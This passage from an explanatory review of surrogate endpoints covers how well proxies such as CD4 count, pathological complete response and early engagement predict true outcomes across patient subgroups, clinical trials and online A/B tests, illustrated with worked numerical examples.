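| Patients in the new trial | Measuring Y | Using S, ignoring W | Using S, accounting for W |
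|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a weak proxy | 14.1 (100%) | 14.5 (98%) | 6.3 (95%) |
| Only those with a weak proxy, larger effect | 33.7 (100%) | 39.1 (100%) | 13.0 (100%) |
| Only those with a strong proxy | 13.3 (69%) | 7.6 (64%) | 12.5 (67%) |
| Only those with a strong proxy, where S is useless for the rest | 13.3 (69%) | 6.0 (58%) | 12.5 (67%) |
| Same mix as the earlier study | 19.1 (96%) | 14.6 (98%) | 14.7 (95%) |

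In the second row, ignoring W gave an estimate of 39.1 with a standard error of 3.5, compared with 33.7 and 1.6 when the researchers measured Y. Accounting for W affected the size of the estimate much more than the power to detect an effect. It raised power by at most 9 percentage points, and lowered it by 3 points when the mix of patients had not changed.

In simulations where the treatment affected neither the true outcome nor the proxy S, both tests using S gave false positives in about 6 percent of repetitions, close to the intended 5 percent. These simulations did not test how often false positives would occur if a treatment changed S but had no effect on the true outcome. The method assumes that this case does not arise, because it requires the conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox to hold at every value of W.

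Another assumption is that untreated patients with the same S and W have the same average Y in both studies. This is plausible if both control groups receive the same usual care. The statisticians call this assumption very strong, but any method that uses information from an earlier study requires a similar one.

Ignoring W can bias the predicted effect even when both studies recruit the same mix of patients. The paper constructs such a case, in which patients with high W tend to have high S and also gain more Y from each point of S. Among untreated patients, Y rises steeply with S, partly because those with high S tend to have high W. The treatment raises S but does not change W. If it doubles everyone's S, the uncorrected method predicts 1.83 times the true effect.

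The three statisticians used ACTG 320 to analyse a second HIV trial, ACTG 193A, whose 657 patients had CD4 counts of 50 or less. Its third drug was nevirapine instead of indinavir. The estimated effect on the amount of virus was −0.07 (standard error 0.02) when they ignored the starting CD4 count and −0.10 (0.03) when they accounted for it. Both estimates were highly significant. Lower is better, so the corrected estimate was more favourable, as expected in patients for whom the proxy is strong. The public data don't include the amount of virus, so nobody can use them to check which estimate was closer.

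### Finding the patients for whom the proxy works

*Using a Surrogate with Heterogeneous Utility to Test for a Treatment Effect* advises against using a proxy in place of the objective for every patient if the proxy is strong for some and weak for others. Researchers could use the proxy only for the patients in whom it is strong, but they would first have to identify those patients, and more than one characteristic may affect its strength.

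Smoothing becomes impractical with several characteristics. Dividing three characteristics into five bands each creates 125 groups, so the average group would contain fewer than seven of ACTG 320's 830 patients. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Knowlton and others that searches a grid of patient characteristics for regions where the proportion of treatment effect explained (PTE) exceeds a chosen threshold. The method corrects for the number of places it checks. Li and colleagues note that the search slows as characteristics are added and may miss regions with complicated boundaries.

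Knowlton and Parast extend the approach to data from studies that did not randomise treatment. They first split the data in two, using one half to fit statistical models and the other to make predictions. The models can be straight lines, smooth curves or a regression forest, which averages the predictions of 2,000 decision trees. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Fit one model for treated patients and another for untreated patients, each predicting Y from the baseline characteristics. The difference between their predictions for a patient is the total effect.
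2. Fit a model that predicts what the patient's S would be without treatment.
3. Fit two more models, one for each treatment group, that predict Y from both S and the characteristics. Enter the predicted untreated S into both. The difference between their predictions is the remaining effect.
4. Calculate PTE from the two effects, and repeat the analysis on 200 resampled datasets to obtain a confidence interval.

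Step 3 uses one typical value of S for each kind of patient instead of the full range of values. This can distort PTE unless the gap between treated and untreated patients changes linearly with S.

Without randomisation, the method also depends on the serious assumption that the baseline characteristics include everything that affects both who receives the treatment and how S or Y turns out. If doctors gave a drug mainly to healthier patients and nobody recorded how healthy they were, both the total effect and the remaining effect would be biased, and their ratio could be wrong in either direction. Knowlton and Parast apply the method to HbA1c as a proxy for fasting blood glucose, which is already closely related to it.

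### Measuring the objective only where the proxy is weak

Knowlton and Parast (2025) develop a mixed design. Researchers use an earlier study to identify patients for whom the proxy is valid. In the new trial, they measure only the proxy in those patients and measure the true objective in everyone else. They then combine the results into one estimate of the average effect.

In the example with men and women, researchers running the trial with 95 percent men would measure Y only in the women, where the effect is 37, and use the proxy for the men, where it predicts 74. The combined estimate is 0.05 × 37 + 0.95 × 74 = 72.15, close to the true 74.05, and 95 percent of patients would not need the expensive measurement. In the trial with 95 percent women, the estimate would be almost perfect, but the design would avoid few of these measurements.

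The mixed design may detect a real effect less often than a trial that measures Y in everyone, because the proxy misses any benefit that bypasses it. If the mixed design needs 1,150 patients to match the power of a conventional trial with 1,000, and researchers measure Y in half of the 1,150, they take 575 measurements of Y instead of 1,000. The design saves money if the 425 measurements they avoid would cost more than recruiting 150 extra patients and measuring the proxy.

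The design also depends on choosing the right patients. If researchers pick the groups with the highest estimated PTE in the earlier study, some of those estimates will be high by chance, so the proxy will tend to do worse in the new trial than in the earlier study.

### Gefitinib

Regulators face this problem when they approve drugs based on a proxy. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions if their effect on a proxy is reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. The manufacturer has to confirm the benefit in later trials. Li and colleagues report that the FDA has withdrawn such approvals for 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them after 2020, and for nine other drugs.

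Gefitinib, the lung cancer drug approved in 2003, is cited as a case where the strength of a proxy, tumour shrinkage, varies between patients. Tumours shrank in about 10.6 percent of patients, the drug showed no overall survival benefit, and results were much better in patients with EGFR mutations. But we would also expect these results if tumour shrinkage were an equally good proxy in everyone.

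Suppose 15 percent of patients have the mutation, and tumour shrinkage adds six months of life on average, whether or not the patient has the mutation. Tumours never shrink in the control arm. These numbers are invented, but chosen to give an overall response rate close to the real one.

| | Tumours that shrink | Average gain in survival | Gain if two thirds of control patients with the mutation later take gefitinib |
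|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation (15% of patients) | 60% | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| No mutation (85%) | 2% | 0.12 months | 0.12 months |
| All patients | 10.7% | 0.64 months | 0.28 months |

The average gain is less than three weeks, which a trial could easily fail to detect. The drug may have shrunk too few tumours to change the average much, so the lack of an overall survival benefit does not show that shrinkage was a poor proxy for any patient. Breaking the proxy down by subgroup would have revealed the difference here, but not in ACCORD, where the proxy improved about equally in both age groups.

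The last column shows what happens when patients switch treatment. Patients in the control arm often take the new drug once their cancer grows. If it helps them, they live longer, which shrinks the difference in survival between the arms but not the difference in first tumour response. Patients with the mutation now appear to gain only 2 months per shrunken tumour (1.2 / 0.6), compared with 6 months for the others (0.12 / 0.02). An analyst could conclude that the proxy is weaker in patients with the mutation, when the only difference is that more of them switched.

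Switching treatment after the cancer grows can affect how long patients live overall but not how long they live before it grows, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions. Li and colleagues refer to "clear survival benefits" in patients with the mutation but don't say which measure they mean. The gefitinib results are therefore good evidence that a drug's effect can vary between patients, but weak evidence that a proxy's validity does.

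Stronger evidence would require a very large trial. If 2 percent of tumours without the mutation shrink, a trial that treated 1,000 patients without it would have only 20 shrunken tumours for the comparison.

Li and colleagues' method does not fully separate the two explanations either. It groups patients by the size of the effect that passes through the proxy, which is b(x) · e(x). This product can be small because a change in the proxy brings little benefit or because the drug barely changes the proxy.

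### The limits of dividing up one trial

Subgroups quickly become too small to estimate the proportion of the treatment effect explained by the proxy (PTE). Dividing a trial into four equal groups with the same effect doubles the standard error in each, so a total effect of four standard errors in the whole trial is only two standard errors in each group. By Freedman and colleagues' calculation, this lowers the chance of showing that a perfect proxy explains more than half of the effect from 92 to 39 percent. The proxy may therefore seem to fail in a group only because the group has too few patients.

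Testing many characteristics creates the opposite risk. If PTE is constant across subgroups and a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a few characteristics in advance, for biological reasons, and by correcting for the number of tests. Both steps make them more likely to miss a difference they had not thought of.

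PTE is also least reliable in subgroups where the total treatment effect is close to zero, because a small error in estimating that effect can move PTE from strongly negative to far above 100 percent. Researchers are often most worried about these patients, who could be given a useless drug if the proxy improves without any benefit. For such a group, reporting the effects on S and Y separately, each with its confidence interval, is more informative than reporting their ratio.

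Even a large trial with a few well-chosen subgroups can test a proxy only for the treatments it compares. ACTG 320 can show that the CD4 count was a better proxy for indinavir's effect in patients who started with low counts, but not whether the same is true of nevirapine, because it randomised no patients to that drug.

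## Meta-analyses that compare effects across many trials

A single trial gives one estimate of a treatment's effect on the proxy S and one of its effect on the objective Y, which isn't enough to show how the two effects are related. If an app adds 4 points to quiz scores and 2 points to conversation, the Spanish teacher might expect an app that adds 2 quiz points to add 1 conversation point, but she would be assuming that the two effects are proportional. In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) proposed combining many randomised trials to see whether larger effects on S come with larger effects on Y.

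### Individual-level and trial-level R²

For each trial i, the method fits two equations:

S = average S in the control arm + αᵢ · Z + the patient's own deviation

Y = average Y in the control arm + βᵢ · Z + the patient's own deviation

Here αᵢ is the treatment's effect on the proxy in trial i, and βᵢ is its effect on the objective. A patient's deviation is the difference between her result and the average for her arm.

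R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another quantity predicts, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between patients' deviations in S and their deviations in Y. It is high if patients with a better S than others in the same arm also tend to have a better Y. Trial-level R², in its simplest form, is the squared correlation between αᵢ and βᵢ across trials. It is high if a treatment's effect on S predicts its effect on Y. Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid only if both R² values are close enough to 1.

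The table below uses invented data to show how much the two can differ. Each of the six apps has its own randomised trial, large enough to measure the effects almost exactly.

| App | Effect on quiz score | Effect on conversation, if the quiz is a good guide to apps | Effect on conversation, if the quiz is a poor guide to apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 |
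| D | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Individual-level R² | | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Trial-level R² | | 0.91 | 0.00 |

Suppose keenness accounts for 90 percent of the variation in both quiz scores and conversation within each arm, and the rest is unrelated noise. The two then have a correlation of 0.9 and an individual-level R² of 0.81. Each app adds a fixed number of points to everyone's quiz score and another to everyone's conversation score. Adding a constant to every score in an arm does not change the correlation within it, so the individual-level R² stays at 0.81 however large or small the apps' effects are. If the quiz is a poor guide, a teacher who picks app F for its quiz results gets a 1-point gain in conversation, when app B would have given her 3.

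Meta-analysis can work even when the treatments have no average effect, a case in which PTE is useless. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) gives an example from advanced colorectal cancer. The proxy was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and the objective was overall survival. The treatment had almost no average effect on either. The PTE was 0.51, with a confidence interval from −4.97 to 5.99. The trial-level R² was 0.57, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.72, because the small effects on the proxy and the objective still varied together across groups of patients.

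Buyse and colleagues applied the method to four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. Four trials were too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a small trial, which gave 50 units. The R² between time to progression and survival was 0.89 at the individual level and 0.94 at the trial level. They concluded that time to progression could replace survival as an endpoint, although this would save only a modest amount of time because most patients died within a year of progression.

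Splitting trials into hospitals left some units with very few patients. If one arm of a small unit happens to get healthier patients, both S and Y will look better in that arm, so chance alone can make the effects correlate. A model that allows for this gave a similar R² of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017. A more basic limitation is that all 50 units compared the same two drug combinations. The high R² shows that the effects of one treatment on S and Y varied together between hospitals, which is weaker evidence about a new drug than 50 trials of different drugs would be.

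### The surrogate threshold effect

It is hard to say how high the trial-level R² has to be. The surrogate threshold effect avoids this problem by measuring the proxy's quality in the proxy's own units. Molenberghs defines it as the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a statistically significant effect on the true endpoint.

Even with unlimited data on past trials and on the new one, a prediction of the effect on Y has a variance of

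(1 − trial-level R²) · (variance of βᵢ between trials).

Suppose the effects of apps on conversation have a standard deviation of 1 point and their effects on quiz scores have a standard deviation of 1.73 points. Suppose also that an app with no effect on quiz scores is predicted to have no effect on conversation.

| Trial-level R² | Predicted conversation points per quiz point | Standard deviation of the prediction error | Surrogate threshold effect |
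|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.96 quiz points |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 5.9 quiz points |

In the upper row, the 95 percent prediction interval extends 0.98 points (1.96 × 0.50) on either side of the prediction. Its lower end is above zero only if the app raises quiz scores by more than 1.96 points (0.98 / 0.50). If no app has raised them by more than 4 points, the quiz can be useful in the upper row but could not establish a benefit in the lower row.

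Estimation error raises the threshold when there are few past trials or the new trial is small. A subgroup with few past trials will therefore tend to have a higher threshold than the whole population, even if the proxy works equally well in both.

### Breast cancer: tumours that disappear before surgery

Some patients with early breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery. They have a pathological complete response (pCR) if a pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the tissue removed during surgery. Researchers know the result within months, while survival differences can take many years to appear.

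The FDA set up an international working group to test pCR as a proxy. *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports the group's analysis of 11,955 patients from 12 trials. The group defined pCR as no invasive cancer in the breast or the lymph nodes under the arm, and 18 percent of patients achieved it. Patients with pCR died at about a third of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.36, 95 percent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.42).

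The association differed between tumour types. Some tumours have hormone receptors, and some have an excess of the protein HER2, which the drug trastuzumab targets. Triple-negative tumours have neither.

| Tumour subtype | Patients | Achieved pCR | Hazard ratio for death, pCR against no pCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative, grade 1 or 2 | 1,986 | 7.5% | 0.47 (0.21–1.07) |
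| Hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative, grade 3 | 630 | 16.2% | 0.29 (0.13–0.65) |
| HER2-positive, hormone-receptor-positive, with trastuzumab | 385 | 30.9% | 0.56 (0.23–1.37) |
| HER2-positive, hormone-receptor-negative, with trastuzumab | 364 | 50.3% | 0.08 (0.03–0.22) |
| Triple-negative | 1,157 | 33.6% | 0.16 (0.11–0.25) |

The table shows that pCR predicts an individual patient's survival better in triple-negative tumours than in many hormone-receptor-positive tumours, but not whether pCR can be used to judge treatments. To test that, Cortazar and colleagues compared treatments' effects on pCR with their effects on long-term outcomes in ten randomised comparisons, with 9,440 patients. The trial-level R² was 0.24 for overall survival (0.00 to 0.70) and 0.03 for event-free survival (0.00 to 0.25), which also counts recurrence and progression. They found no trial-level correlation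 within the subtypes either, including those in which pCR predicted patients' survival best.

One reason may be that in most trials the treatments barely differed in their effect on pCR, with gaps of 1 to 11 percentage points between arms. If pCR itself causes a 15-point improvement in five-year survival, raising the pCR rate by 5 points would raise survival by only 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points. Random variation and any other effects of the treatments could easily obscure a difference that small.

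The exception was NOAH, in which adding trastuzumab to chemotherapy raised the pCR rate from 15 to 35 percent and five-year event-free survival by 13 percentage points, although patients in the trastuzumab arm also continued the drug after surgery. Cortazar and colleagues suggest that mixing subtypes may have obscured a trial-level association, and they think trials of targeted drugs in a single subtype might still reveal one.

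Another explanation, from *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022), is that doctors act on the proxy and may give more aggressive treatment after surgery to patients who do not achieve pCR. Suppose a new drug raises the pCR rate from 20 to 40 percent, and 90 percent of patients with pCR survive ten years, compared with 60 percent of the others. The drug raises ten-year survival across all patients from 66 to 72 percent. If treatment after surgery then raises survival among patients without pCR to 80 percent, the same drug raises survival across all patients only from 82 to 84 percent. The benefit per extra pCR has fallen by two thirds, although the drug and the tumours are the same. If such a treatment exists for only one subtype, pCR will become a weaker proxy in that subtype alone.

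### Later evidence on breast cancer

Later trial-level analyses have not supported pCR as a surrogate either. Oriecuia and Specchia (2021), in *Evaluation of pathological complete response as surrogate endpoint*, found that it was not a valid trial-level surrogate for disease-free or overall survival. Excluding small trials or those with short follow-up did not change this, nor did measuring the effect on pCR as an absolute difference. They advise against using pCR as the primary endpoint in trials meant to support approval.

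Conforti and Loibl (2025), in *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials*, analysed 15 treatment comparisons with 12,247 patients. The trial-level R² between pathological complete response (pCR) and overall survival was 0.07 (interval 0.00 to 0.48), and the association was weak in every subgroup they examined. pCR therefore seems to be a poor proxy for judging treatments across subtypes, at least for the treatments tested so far, and there is little evidence that it is a good proxy in some subtypes but not in others.

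Conforti and Loibl found more variation with a different proxy, invasive disease-free survival, which measures how long patients live without their cancer returning in an invasive form. Its trial-level R² was 0.46 overall (0.08 to 0.71) and between 0.5 and 0.7 in most subgroups. It was at least 0.7 for triple-negative, grade 1 or 2, and lobular tumours. They recommend this proxy for many subgroups, but not for hormone-receptor-positive disease. The pattern is somewhat puzzling, because most lobular and low-grade tumours are hormone-receptor-positive. With only 15 comparisons, some of the differences between subgroups could be due to chance.

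The R² for invasive disease-free survival also rose substantially as follow-up lengthened to 36 months, but improved little after 48 months. The ASCO Post's *Distant Disease–Free Survival as a Surrogate for Overall Survival* describes another pooled analysis, of German trials, in which survival without distant spread was a "robust" surrogate in many patients with early breast cancer.

Researchers also continue to publish patient-level evidence. *Pathological complete response as a surrogate to improved survival* combined studies of 12,535 patients with HER2-positive cancer and found that those with a pathological complete response (pCR) had better event-free survival (hazard ratio 0.67). Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pathological complete response and long-term outcomes after neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer*, examined the association by subtype in a cohort of 3,803 patients. Such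 studies cannot show whether a drug that raises the pCR rate prolongs lives, however many patients they include.

Buyse and colleagues reported a high trial-level R² in breast cancer in 2022. Across eight trials of drugs against HER2 given after surgery, with 21,480 patients, the R² between disease-free survival and overall survival was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00). This may be somewhat optimistic because the analysis excluded one outlying trial. Using disease-free survival as a proxy could still save a lot of time, because a fifth of patients had a recurrence or died within about 6 years, while it took about 13 years for a fifth to die.

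### Colorectal cancer: the drug's mechanism and the tumour's genes

A proxy's value can change as treatment changes. Buyse and colleagues' 2022 review compares two meta-analyses of progression-free survival as a proxy for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer. The trial-level R² was 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) in ten trials from a time when only treatments based on fluorouracil, an older chemotherapy drug, were available after progression. It was 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) in a more recent collection of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that switching to effective treatments after progression can weaken the link between the two measures.

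Some of the newer drugs block EGFR, a protein that helps tumours grow. Mutations in a gene called KRAS make tumours resistant to these drugs, so KRAS status is an obvious way to divide patients into subgroups. In *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, Poad, Khan and colleagues (2022) compared these subgroups using 66 randomised trials. Progression-free survival was strongly related to overall survival across all the data and in each KRAS group, and the relationship appeared stronger within individual classes of treatment. They found little evidence that KRAS status affected the validity of the proxies.

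As with gefitinib, a difference in a drug's effect between subgroups does not establish a difference in how well the proxy works. KRAS status determines whether some drugs work, but if an EGFR drug delays progression and prolongs life in patients without a KRAS mutation and does neither in patients with one, progression-free survival correctly indicates the drug's effect on survival in both groups.

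Tumour response, meaning that the tumour shrinks, was a less consistent proxy. It was weak for both progression-free and overall survival across all the trials, but better within the class of treatments that combined an EGFR drug with chemotherapy. Within that class, it also predicted progression-free survival better in patients without a KRAS mutation. Poad and colleagues did not find this in patients with a mutation, but their data on those patients were limited, so this is weak evidence of a real difference.

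### Sharing information between treatment classes

Researchers who suspect that a proxy works differently for different classes of drug can analyse each class separately, but many classes have only a handful of trials. Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships*, developed two models that let each class learn from the others. Both assume that, in class j,

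true effect on Y = λ₀ⱼ + λ₁ⱼ · (true effect on S) + variation with standard deviation ψⱼ.

For a good proxy, the intercept λ₀ⱼ should be zero, so that a treatment with no effect on S is predicted to have no effect on Y. The slope λ₁ⱼ should differ from zero, and ψⱼ should be close to zero, so that little variation remains unexplained.

The full-exchangeability model assumes that the slopes of all the classes come from one normal distribution, and it does the same for the intercepts. This pulls the estimates for each class towards the overall average, most strongly in classes with few trials. Suppose the slopes of established classes average 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new class has an estimated slope of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.5. Weighting each number by the inverse of its variance gives

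(0.6 / 0.25 + 1.6 / 0.09) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / 0.09) ≈ 1.3.

If the new class resembles the others, 1.3 is probably a better estimate of its slope than 0.6. But if its true slope is 0.6, the model predicts more than twice the true benefit from a given change in the proxy.

The partial-exchangeability model is designed to prevent this. For each class, it gives some weight to the possibility that the slope comes from the common distribution and the rest to the possibility that it is unrelated to the slopes in the other classes. The data determine the final weights.

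Papanikos and colleagues tested the models on simulated data from five classes. In one scenario, each class had 4 to 10 trials, and the proxy was strong in three classes and weak in two. When the classes were analysed separately, the strong class with only 4 trials passed the criteria for a good proxy in 6 percent of simulations, compared with 82 percent under full exchangeability and 80 percent under partial exchangeability. All three methods wrongly passed the weak classes in at most 7 percent of simulations. This was a favourable test because the slopes ranged only from 0.4 to 0.8, and the classes differed mainly in how much variation remained around the line.

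They also simulated one class with a slope of 0.6 and four with slopes between 1.55 and 1.70. With few trials per class, the average error in the slopes was 0.17 for full exchangeability, 0.15 for separate analyses and 0.14 for partial exchangeability. But when the unusual class had only 4 trials, the partial exchangeability model still gave a weight of 0.80 to the possibility that it was like the others. With 8 trials in every class, this weight fell to 0.31. The model needs data to detect an exception, and a class of drugs with a new mechanism has few trials.

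### What trial averages can hide

Even the whole collection of trials is often small. If the proxy is unrelated to the objective across trials, ten equally precise trials will still give a trial-level R² above 0.40 about one time in twenty, and four trials will give one above 0.90 about as often. The models can also be hard to fit with few trials. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues in 2000, where effects differed little between trials, the fitting procedure for the full model succeeded in 98 percent of runs with 50 trials but only 44 percent with ten.

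Each trial contributes only an average, and adding more trials would not solve this problem. Suppose half of the patients in every trial belong to group A, in which each point of S adds 2 points of Y, and half belong to group B, in which S has no effect on Y. If every drug raises S equally in both groups, the average effect on Y equals the average effect on S in every trial. The trial-level R² is then 1, even though the proxy is useless in group B. A new drug that raises S by 4 points in group B and leaves S unchanged in group A would raise average S by 2 points. The meta-analysis would predict an average gain of 2 points in Y, but the actual gain would be zero.

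To detect when a proxy tracks the true objective in only some subgroups, researchers can calculate the effects on both separately for each subgroup within each trial. This usually requires data on individual patients. Comparing trials that enrolled different kinds of patients is less reliable, because those trials may also differ in their drugs, follow-up and later treatment.

When a drug works by a new mechanism, no analysis of older drugs can rule out a failure like torcetrapib's. Buyse and colleagues wrote in 2000 that it takes a "leap of faith" to assume the old relationship between effects will hold. They thought the justification had to be mainly biological, with the statistics as supporting evidence.

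### How regulators limit the use of a proxy

Regulators deal with some of this uncertainty by accepting a proxy only for particular uses. The FDA's public table of surrogate endpoints lists the disease, patient population, type of approval and drug's mechanism of action for each one. A listing does not guarantee that the agency will accept the endpoint for another drug. It decides case by case, and also considers which treatments are already available.

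The FDA's policy on pCR is similarly narrow. Its 2012 guidance covers accelerated approval of treatments given before surgery for high-risk, early-stage breast cancer. According to *Treatment Strategies for Residual Disease following Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy*, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency endorsed pCR as an endpoint because it correlates highly with clinical outcomes. That correlation is between individual patients' responses and their outcomes. Trial-level analyses since then have not shown that pCR predicts a treatment's effect on outcomes better in high-risk disease than in other breast cancer.

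Cortazar and colleagues, several of whom worked at the FDA, nevertheless argued that a drug that markedly increases pCR could be reasonably likely to improve long-term outcomes. The agency accepts pCR for accelerated approval but not for full approval. Buyse and colleagues called this position ambiguous in 2022, because nobody had demonstrated trial-level surrogacy, but they considered it clinically tenable.

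## Collections of online experiments

Meta-analyses of medical trials rarely include more than a few dozen trials, but internet companies run far more experiments. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the current version of its product and others a changed version. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year.

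Most tests last three days to three months, but the companies care about outcomes over quarters or years, such as whether people keep using the service. The companies therefore have much data on the proxy S and little on the objective Y.

### The surrogate index

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a surrogate index, which combines several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

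1. In past data that include both short-term and long-term outcomes, fit a model that predicts Y from the short-term outcomes S and the baseline characteristics X.
2. In a new experiment that records only S and X, use the model to predict each person's Y.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control arm from the average in the treatment arm.

Suppose the Spanish teacher's past records give a predicted conversation score of 10 + 2 × (quiz score) + 0.5 × (minutes of speaking a week). A new app raises quiz scores by 1 point but cuts speaking by 6 minutes a week. The index predicts that conversation scores will change by 2 − 3 = −1 point, although the app would look good on quiz scores alone.

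*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. Assignment in the new experiment must be as good as random, which an A/B test ensures. The Prentice criterion must hold for the short-term outcomes taken together, among people with the same X. And people with the same S and X must have the same average Y in the past data and in the new experiment.

Adding short-term outcomes makes it more plausible that they capture every route from the intervention to Y, but it does not remove unmeasured common causes of those outcomes and Y, such as the pupils' keenness. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that these causes can make the index overestimate long-term effects, or even predict a gain where there is a loss. Many of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop doubted that a media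 platform could ever measure all such causes, which include free time, since people with more of it use a service more both this week and next year. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the radio service Pandora, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, some with the wrong sign.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates of a treatment's effect from an index built from short-term data with estimates from actual revenue over 18 months. The two were indistinguishable once the index included more than a month of data. The study also used the index to choose whom to treat. Choosing people by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

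### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested a simple surrogate index at Netflix. The A/B tests compared personalisation algorithms and had 1,098 treatment arms in total. The objective was a user's average daily outcome over 63 days, and the index predicted it from the same outcome on each of the first 14 days.

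The index and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. If Netflix had launched every change with a significant benefit on the index, 79 percent of the launched changes would also have had a significant benefit at 63 days (the precision). The launches would have included 65 percent of all changes with a significant benefit at 63 days (the recall). None of the launched changes would have been significantly harmful at 63 days.

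The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 percent of the 63-day results were not significant, and labeling every result "not significant" would therefore give 79 percent agreement. The figure also seems slightly too high. Only 13.5 percent of the index's results were significant, compared with 21 percent of the 63-day results, so the two must differ in at least 7.5 percent of cases, which limits agreement to 92.5 percent. The first 14 days also make up more than a fifth of the 63 days that the index is meant to predict.

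Precision and recall are more informative. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with a recall of 65 percent, Netflix would need about 53 percent more experiments to find the same gains, while two-week tests could raise its testing capacity by up to 300 percent. The calculation assumes that extra experiments cost almost nothing and that the additional ideas would be as good as the current ones. The comparison also uses average effects over all users, so it can't show whether the first two weeks are misleading for a particular group.

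*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix later used 123 past tests to compare an existing proxy with a new one. The researchers picked tests like the ones where they planned to use the proxy, all of which were attempts to raise engagement through changes inside the product. Netflix adopted the new proxy.

### Changes for which early results mislead

The workshop experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. They said reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to get online game players to spend money, and some pricing experiments.

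Sigerson and colleagues give several examples in which changing quality affected use differently in the short and long term. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off some of the rules that kept low-quality posts, such as clickbait, out of their feeds. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. When the search engine Bing deliberately made its results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often.

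Early engagement therefore seems to be a good proxy for many product changes but a bad one for changes to content quality. A company that validated it on a random sample of past tests might miss this, because quality changes could be a small part of the sample. The experts generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only for experiments of the same class. One described a team that finds that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days well, and then raises the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seventh day.

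Nobody knows how rare reversals are, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The experts suspect that published work exaggerates their frequency because reversals make interesting papers. But companies usually end tests early when the first results look bad, so they have few chances to see a loss turn into a gain.

### Noise that looks like a relationship

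A large archive of experiments can also make a useless proxy look good. As with the small hospital units in the ovarian cancer analysis, chance differences between the arms can make the estimated effects on S and Y move together, even if no intervention had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues suggest checking for this by randomly shuffling which users are labeled as belonging to each arm and recalculating the "effects". Any two measures that are correlated between users will still show a strong relationship across these placebo experiments.

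One remedy is to split each test's users randomly into two halves and estimate the effect on S in one half and the effect on Y in the other. The intervention's true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

### PROXIMA's fragile segments

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a score that penalises a proxy for failing in particular groups of users, called segments. A segment in an experiment is "fragile" if the treatment's effect on the proxy in that segment has the opposite sign from its effect on the long-term outcome among all users. The fragility rate is the share of segments that are fragile across all experiments.

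The paper applies the score to two public datasets. In an advertising dataset from Criteo, with 14 million observations, the best proxies matched the outcome's overall direction in all 50 experiments and had a fragility rate of 13 percent. In KuaiRec, a dataset from a short-video platform, they matched the outcome's overall direction in 29 of 30 experiments, but their fragility rate was 68 percent. Amudala concludes that proxies vary much more between segments in video recommendation than in advertising.

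This conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, which compares the proxy in one segment with the outcome in the whole population. The invented cases below show the consequences. The majority makes up 80 percent of pupils in each. The flashcards and the word game are the apps from the earlier example, where a quiz point is worth +1 conversation point for the majority and −2 for the minority. For the textbook, a quiz point is worth +1 for everyone.

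| | Quiz effect (majority, minority) | Conversation effect (majority, minority) | Conversation effect, all pupils | Fragile segments | Segments where the quiz has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashcards | +1, +1 | +1, −2 | +0.4 | None | Minority |
| Word game | +0.5, +4 | +0.5, −8 | −1.2 | Both | Minority |
| Textbook | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +0.6 | Minority | None |

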